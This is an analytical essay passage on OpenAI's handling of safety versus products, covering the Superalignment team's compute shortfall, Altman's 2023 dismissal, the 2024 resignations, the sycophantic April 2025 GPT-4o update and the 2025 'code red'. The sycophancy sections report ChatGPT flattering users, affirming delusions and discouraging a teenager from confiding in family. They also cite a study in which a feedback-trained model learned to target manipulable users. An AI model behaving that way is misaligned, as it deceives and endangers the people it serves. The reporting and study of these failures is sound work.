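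OpenAI didn't keep its promise on any natural reading of it. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI's leadership reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Murati was among those who took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

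These accounts are anonymous, and Kahn's article does not give the executives' reasons for refusing. Some refusals may have been reasonable. The team had about 25 people left when it closed, in a company that had employed roughly 700 the previous November, so a fifth of the chips would have been five or six times its share of the staff. A research manager could have thought that another group would make better use of them. But OpenAI knew the team would be small when it chose the figure, and it could have promised less if it doubted that alignment research could use so much computing power.

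The sources also differed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account of a struggle for chips and said it had got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over its allocation. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. Both accounts could be right if the shortage began early and then got worse. If the team's access did depend on Sutskever, the 20 per cent promise had never really been binding.

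OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and Brockman had already replied publicly to Leike's criticism, thanking him for his work and writing that "we need to keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach based more on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. In the passages that Kahn quotes, they didn't mention the promised 20 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a similar figure for the extra computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its models, which is separate from the 2023 promise.

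### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a director, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other directors who had voted against Altman then left the board.

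Many people thought this made the conflict between safety and products public. The product builders and the more cautious staff whom Hao described had been growing apart for a year. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, identifies hiring as one source of strain. Hundreds of people had joined since ChatGPT's launch, often from product, sales and marketing jobs, while the earlier staff came from AI research or safety.

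Brockman disagrees. When Stratechery asked him in September 2026 what had happened, he blamed "interpersonal tensions" that the leadership had failed to deal with in time. He did not think ChatGPT's success had directly caused it, though he acknowledged that people at OpenAI felt the stakes more heavily as the technology advanced. He also said OpenAI had carried a lot of "management debt" until a couple of years earlier. Brockman was not a neutral observer. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board heard at the time that Brockman and Altman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

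She testified in Musk v. Altman, a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and OpenAI answered that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company. Several of the people involved testified under oath, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Musk's side also stood to benefit from witnesses who thought badly of Altman.

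Much of what they described fits Brockman's account fairly well. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". Taken literally, that means his doubts began before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the product's success can't have caused them. Murati, who had run much of the work on products, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She had also taken part in refusing chips to Superalignment, so distrust of Altman extended beyond people who wanted to put safety research first.

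Altman rejected the charge. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Other testimony makes it harder to separate questions of honesty from the pressure to release products quickly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company became less focused on research and more on products during her years there. She described Microsoft putting GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyers also claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. They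 put this to David Schizer, a law professor they were paying as an expert on nonprofits, who said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His opinion assumed the claim was true, so it isn't evidence for it. But if an executive did mislead people about a safety review to get a model out sooner, that would be both a failure of candour and a result of commercial pressure.

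McCauley's evidence supports the same conclusion. She listed Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and senior staff's complaints about him. She also said the directors doubted whether a nonprofit board could supervise the business beneath it when the safety stakes were about to rise. A board whose main job is to stop a product launch if necessary depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is launching. In an ordinary start-up, the same personal failings might have had milder consequences, such as the appointment of a new chief operating officer.

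Commercial speed therefore seems more likely to have made the distrust matter so much than to have caused it. Brockman is probably right that ChatGPT did not lead directly to the dismissal, but his account leaves out how the outcome affected safety work. The board had used its greatest power, and employees had forced it to back down within a week, so staff who had counted on the nonprofit to halt the commercial side now had less reason to count on it. Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

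### The resignations of 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike followed almost immediately with a post that began "I resigned". Fortune (2024) noted that they left after Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over a leak. Aschenbrenner had contributed to the announcement of the Superalignment team in July 2023.

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May in a series of posts, collected on the forum page *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

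OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was closing the group and moving them to other parts of the company. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Sutskever soon founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that is holding off on releasing any products.

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left various OpenAI teams in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By September he estimated that half of the company's safety staff had left, according to *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI* (Hetzner, 2024). That is one critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. Goldman found in May that many dozens of employees were still working on safety.

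OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company in public, and anyone who refused to sign would also lose the shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. The threat of losing shares may still have kept some complaints private before May 2024, and it is partly why so much of the evidence about the team's compute is anonymous.

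Resignations alone are weak evidence that products had displaced safety. After John Schulman, a cofounder, moved to Anthropic, Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research leader, all announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. Murati and McGrew had been involved in refusing the team's requests, yet they stayed only four months longer than Leike. Altman described jobs at that level as "relentless" and "all-consuming", and people can leave any part of a fast-growing company because of exhaustion, rival offers or quarrels. The safety departures are stronger evidence because several of the people who left gave similar reasons.

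Later in the year, OpenAI closed a second group, the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly worried that a few companies would come to control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI let its members look for other jobs inside the company. Campbell found none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left. (Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony also places Superalignment's closure at the end of 2024, but Kahn had reported it in May.) More safety departures and team closures followed in 2026.

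Under cross-examination, Campbell was asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That view is defensible for the mission as a whole, but it fits less well with Superalignment, whose plan called for vast amounts of computing power. The chips in the 2023 promise came largely through Microsoft, which was investing $10 billion in OpenAI that year and wanted products in return. Without the commercial business, OpenAI would have had much less computing power, and a 20 per cent share would have been much smaller.

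### Spreading safety staff out, or protecting them

OpenAI presented the end of Superalignment as a restructuring that would move the team's researchers into the wider research organisation, much as Sutskever had favoured in early 2023. Several safety experts told The Information that the change might be a good idea and that separating the team could have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create conflict between safety staff and other researchers.

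There is a good practical case for having alignment researchers work alongside the people training the next model. They hear about problems while there's still time to change the data or the method, and they don't have to persuade strangers to act on a paper. Alignment methods also have to work inside real training runs. RLHF became standard because it made models more useful as well as better behaved, and a researcher cut off from the main models would have trouble finding the next method like it. Compute may also be easier to get, because an experiment that belongs to the next model's training can use that project's chips, whereas Superalignment had to make separate requests that executives could refuse.

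These advantages apply best to problems in the model a team is about to release. Superalignment was meant to work on systems that didn't exist yet, and no launch depended on its results. A safety researcher on a product team can always find a more urgent fault to fix. After a year, everyone may have done useful safety work, but nobody may have worked on the problem OpenAI set up the team to solve. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike suggests that they accepted this to some extent, since they wanted to put current models ahead of theoretical work on future ones. They could argue that researchers learn more from real models than from speculation, but Leike's team was already running experiments on real models and wanted more chips to run larger ones.

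Spreading people out also changes who can object. A team leader with 25 researchers is better placed to tell the chief executive that a problem is unsolved, and to resign with some effect if nobody listens, than a single specialist whose manager has a launch date. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI a week after Leike, wrote in her exit note, quoted by Goldman, that tech companies can weaken people who raise concerns by dividing them. The Information also had doubts about the new arrangement because it seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that month to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors, who made up half of the eight-person board.

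A protected unit can drift into work that nobody uses, hold chips that would do more good elsewhere, and lead other teams to treat safety as somebody else's job. Yet Superalignment's failure is weak evidence about whether protection works, because the team never had much of it. It had its own name, leaders and four-year goal, but its computing power came up for review every quarter. The separate units that O'Reilly and Tushman describe depend on senior executives to defend them. Sutskever defended Superalignment until November 2023, and nobody with comparable influence took over that role.

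OpenAI could have protected the team better by publishing a schedule of its chip-hours for each year and barring executives from moving them to other work without the board's consent. That would have left fewer chips for ChatGPT's users and the next model when both needed them, and some of the reserved chips might have stood idle. The board would also have had to be willing to overrule the chief executive, which was much harder after November 2023.

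Moving alignment research out of the labs would avoid these fights over chips, but OpenAI has argued that some of the research depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, which outside researchers often lack. It made this argument later, when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an independent research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. If OpenAI is right, part of the work Superalignment was set up to do can only happen inside a company that also needs the chips for its customers.

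## The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised people for almost anything they typed. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users could judge the model's answers, but many of them liked being flattered, and OpenAI was training the model on what they liked. This was a much simpler problem than the one the Superalignment team had worried about, which was that systems would become so capable that people could no longer judge their answers.

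### How approval got into the training

By the start of May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight engineers give each signal shapes how the model behaves.

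The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own plans and quarrels. Someone who asks about their own business idea has a stake in whether it is brilliant, which a hired rater does not.

The new signal could make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the existing reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the existing reward alone, but if both signals count equally, it loses by 0.6 to 0.7. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

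| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Now suppose three teams each propose a change that shifts 15 per cent of the weight towards approval. Each change, tested alone, leaves the honest answer well ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI described something like this. It had combined several changes, including the feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

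OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more briefly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post gives the actual weights of the reward signals, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April. People involved in the work told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. They said people inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025 (*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, republished by To Vima).

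### The tests, and the decision to release

The fullest outside account of the release is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It traces the emphasis on usage back to early 2023, when OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalls that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

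Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Users preferred answers from a version staff called HH, and four employees said those users were also more likely to return daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off, that it did too much to keep the conversation going, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model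 "felt" slightly off. The accounts differ on how clearly anyone named the problem, but in both, people inside OpenAI noticed something wrong before the release, and the company went ahead because the user tests looked good.

Those tests couldn't have been much of a check, because they measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings. A good result meant that the training had worked, but not necessarily that the answers were better. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than ordinary users asking for an opinion on their novel.

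Holmström and Milgrom's multitask argument predicts roughly this outcome, because the case for the update rested on measurements and the testers' objection rested on a feeling. Still, OpenAI had some reason to trust users over its own staff. Its employees had thought little of ChatGPT before launch, and the public had proved them wrong. After that experience, a company will be slow to let the judgement of a few people overrule a favourable test, even if their judgement is good. In this case the testers were right, and OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

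OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began baiting the chatbot into absurd praise. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

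The previous version, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI returned to GG because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the flattery that people were laughing at but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of users.

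### Whether wide use caught the fault

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company discovered its mistake because it had released the model. Chen, the research chief, made this argument on OpenAI's podcast that summer. He said that a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem, that most people hadn't noticed it, and that the company had responded early and with the right seriousness. In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI added that internal tests will never predict everything and that real use helps it find subtle faults in tone and style. It had also learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it said it had seen much less a year earlier.

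Three days is fast, and a lab might have learned nothing more by studying HH in private for another month with the same tests. OpenAI also changed its procedures as a result, promising to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try models before release, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good.

But the A/B tests also measured real use, and their results had been misleading. Public mockery corrected OpenAI, but it works only on faults that people find ridiculous. GG had been out since late March without provoking similar mockery. That month, Altman and other executives had received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These emails weren't complaints. Users who believe the flattery have no reason to report it, so those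 in most trouble are the least likely to appear in the feedback.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In 2020 its policy staff studied Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of them worried about emotional dependence. Krueger, the policy researcher who left a week after Leike, was one of them. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

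### What people choose when they can compare

Controlled studies published since the update help explain why the user tests looked so good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in hypothetical situations and in live conversations with a model. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality in each case.

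In a second study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations made no difference. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that counts only which chatbot people choose would miss that distinction.

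Other results suggest that users' taste for flattery has limits. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant got the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), ahead of two deliberately sycophantic versions. A version built to be objective scored only 3.76 and 3.73, and participants also rated it as less respectful.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants found answers warmer as they became more supportive, up to the point where the model affirmed the user but still gave a balanced analysis. In most conditions, answers more flattering than that seemed less warm, but for conflicts in personal relationships, warmth rose again at the most extreme level of flattery. This fits OpenAI's experience quite well. People mocked HH for its flattery about business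 ideas and IQ scores, but they were much more accepting of milder flattery, or of flattery during a painful private conversation.

Averages can also hide behaviour that affects only some users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model trained on user feedback learned to single out the users most susceptible to manipulation when it could see the traits that identified them. Most users of such a model would notice nothing odd. ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details, and OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

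### Harm to users, and the return of GPT-4o

By November 2025 Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By February 2026 a Californian judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits against the company should proceed together.

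HH was online for only a few days, so it can't account for cases spread over months. Those cases are evidence about GPT-4o more generally, but they aren't conclusive, because a list of cases has no comparison group and people in distress will turn to whatever is at hand. When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, but that figure doesn't separate people ChatGPT made ill from people who were already ill. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but loneliness could cause heavy use as well as result from it. Some users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives. The transcripts are harder to explain away, because they show the chatbot agreeing with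 delusions that a friend would have questioned.

In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users hated the change and said they had lost a friend. Altman gave way almost at once, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

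Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. Over 33 per cent described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22 per cent as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* (2026). People who post in protest are hardly typical users, but OpenAI was now charging them for access to a model it considered less safe.

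Making ChatGPT less sycophantic also lost OpenAI some usage, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). (Its author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic.) In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by year-end. OpenAI began letting people choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

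Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy research team, had to work between these demands. She spent a year on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness, then left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team in January. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The article, republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, doesn't explain what made the mission impossible, and Vallone did not comment. With 800 million weekly users, some would have come to harm under any policy. But many users came back for the warmth that worried her team, and the company had just set a target for getting more users to return.

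OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth they wanted (OpenAI, 2026). Officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the withdrawal, and some users started building their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

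### Advertising and the value of another conversation

Four days before it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. It had postponed work on ads in December to concentrate on the chatbot itself. The first ads went to adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

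Until then, longer chats with free users only cost OpenAI money, unless those users eventually subscribed. Suppose each exchange costs one cent to serve, and OpenAI can show an ad in one exchange out of ten and earn 20 cents from it. The average exchange then brings in two cents, which turns a one-cent loss into a one-cent profit. Ads therefore make anything that keeps people talking, including flattery, more valuable to OpenAI.

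ChatGPT's ads reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). After the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's finance chief put the figure at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is extrapolated from a shopping peak, so the yearly total will probably be lower. Even $3 billion a year would be only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom see no ads.

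Under the rules OpenAI set out in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), ads don't influence answers, advertisers can't see conversations, and the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI has built some of this into the software by having one system write the answer and another pick the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That separation should help stop the chatbot from recommending a sponsor's product. It doesn't affect whether the chatbot is too agreeable in general, since an agreeable answer can bring people back without mentioning any product.

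The way OpenAI sells ads weakens the link between long conversations and revenue. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases, so a two-minute conversation about which tent to buy may earn more than an hour of aimless chat. OpenAI also said at the start that it would not place ads near conversations about health or mental health. If it keeps to that, the most dangerous conversations will earn no ad revenue directly, though the same users may see ads when they ask about something else.

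In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Turley argued on the podcast that a better assistant should need fewer exchanges, so time spent would be the wrong goal. But HH did very well on daily return, and a promise to ignore time spent would not have prevented that version's release. Turley's preferred sign of value is that a user is still coming back three months later. That measure may be harder to raise through flattery, but a lab would have to wait three months for the result of each test.

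## OpenAI's 2025 emergency push on ChatGPT and the dispute over research resources

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. He wanted them to set other projects aside for eight weeks and improve the chatbot. OpenAI grades its emergencies yellow, orange or red, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, and Turley had already declared an orange one in October. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also been taking resources from experimental research to improve the models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff had left because of it. Chen, the research chief, rejected this account and said that long-term research still got most of the company's computing power.

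### What set off the code red

Two weeks before the memo, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. Google said that part of the improvement came from pretraining. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that this surprised many people in the industry, who thought pretraining could bring little further improvement. They also mention rumours that many of OpenAI's own large pretraining runs that year had produced models no better than the old ones.

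Chen gave a more confident account in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast episode released on the day of the memo. He said OpenAI had spent the past six months strengthening its pretraining and already had internal models as good as Gemini 3. But in August 2026 Altman conceded to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on both product direction and pretraining research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

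ChatGPT was still far ahead in users, but Google was catching up. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. Visits to Gemini's rose by 14 per cent to 1.35 billion, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's total. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated OpenAI's share of the business market at 27 per cent and Anthropic's at 40 per cent. OpenAI disputes the figures, and Menlo invests in Anthropic.

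Web traffic had fallen by less than 3 per cent, but a former OpenAI researcher described a larger threat to Kahn and colleagues. If Google's models became clearly better, the researcher said, OpenAI would lose its API business, and Google might then destroy its subscription business too by giving Gemini away. Google could afford to do that for years out of its other profits. Someone familiar with OpenAI's thinking said Altman views a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company has to fight hard before it spreads.

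### What Altman put on hold

Altman asked staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, better at personalisation and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to the list. Altman delayed Pulse, a personal assistant, along with advertising and the agents that OpenAI was building for shopping and health. He also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

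Everything on that list was a product or close to one, and OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping for much of its future revenue. Altman was therefore giving up short-term income to keep ChatGPT's users. The published accounts of the memo don't mention any order to take chips from long-term research.

In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of the Wall Street Journal describe a long-running split inside OpenAI between people who wanted mass popularity and people who wanted great research, and argue that Altman had now sided with the first group. They point to his instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which meant more training on data such as the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update to that model seven months earlier, and Altman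 believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. Training on this feedback had also given daily use a "'wow' bump", according to a person who worked on the model.

Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, defended the code red at a conference a week later. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, quotes him calling it "a way of forcing company focus" and saying that for a company "doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing". Lightcap also said that many businesses do the same from time to time. Chen made a similar point in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Earlier alarms had been about DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had been getting distracted and that the change was good for the team.

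Lightcap's defence is fairly convincing for products. OpenAI had 3,200 employees and was working on a web browser, a video app, shopping, advertising and a hardware device while its main product was losing ground. But repeated emergencies create uncertainty for researchers, whatever any one memo contains. Someone with a three-year project has to wonder how many code reds will interrupt it, and whether a project closer to ChatGPT would be safer.

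The effect of the eight-week push is hard to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December and a new image model on 16 December. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. She said the extra people and attention had helped with the launch, but the code red had not directly determined its timing. Ads appeared in ChatGPT ten weeks after the memo, so the advertising delay was short.

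### How researchers apply for computing power

Researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology before they can start a project, according to a Financial Times investigation that The Irish Times republished.

Chen says that every month or two, he and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, rank about 300 projects from a research group of about 500 people. He told Core Memory that researchers are "very creative" about making backroom deals for chips, and that his hardest decisions are telling teams that OpenAI can't fund their projects at the moment. Brockman says in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (Kim) that the company's most intense internal conversations are about dividing up compute.

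A partial grant can be almost as bad as a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method does slightly worse than the standard one on a small model that takes 1 credit to test, equally well on one that takes 10, and clearly better on one that takes 100. A researcher who needs 111 credits for all three tests but gets 20 can run only the two smaller ones, and will get accurate results that suggest the method is no better than what OpenAI already has.

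In an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, transcribed in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves a large block of compute for the methods it expects to improve general intelligence most as they scale, even when spreading that compute across other projects would do more good in the short term. Otherwise, he said, the company would divide all its compute into small allocations and never do the most important work. He judges a method by whether researchers understand it, whether it will scale, and whether OpenAI can build on it later. These criteria are sensible, but it is usually hard to show that a new idea will scale until somebody has paid for a large test.

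OpenAI has since concentrated its compute further. In June 2026, Chen said on Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that leadership was being more directive. It now gives big allocations to a few bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation, and gives managers flexible pools to spend on ideas they believe in. If they are large enough, these pools could help the small, unfashionable projects that a central ranking tends to reject.

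Demand from users can also take compute from research without anyone judging a project. In March 2025, eight months before the code red, a new image generator in ChatGPT became so popular that OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute from research" to serve it. Brockman, OpenAI's president, called that "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He was arguing for more data centres, which gave him a reason to emphasise the shortage, but he still acknowledged directly that a consumer product had taken chips from research.

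### Who said they lost out

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that in recent months executives had often refused requests for resources from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas properly. A former senior employee said OpenAI was somewhat willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but resources were so hard to get that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

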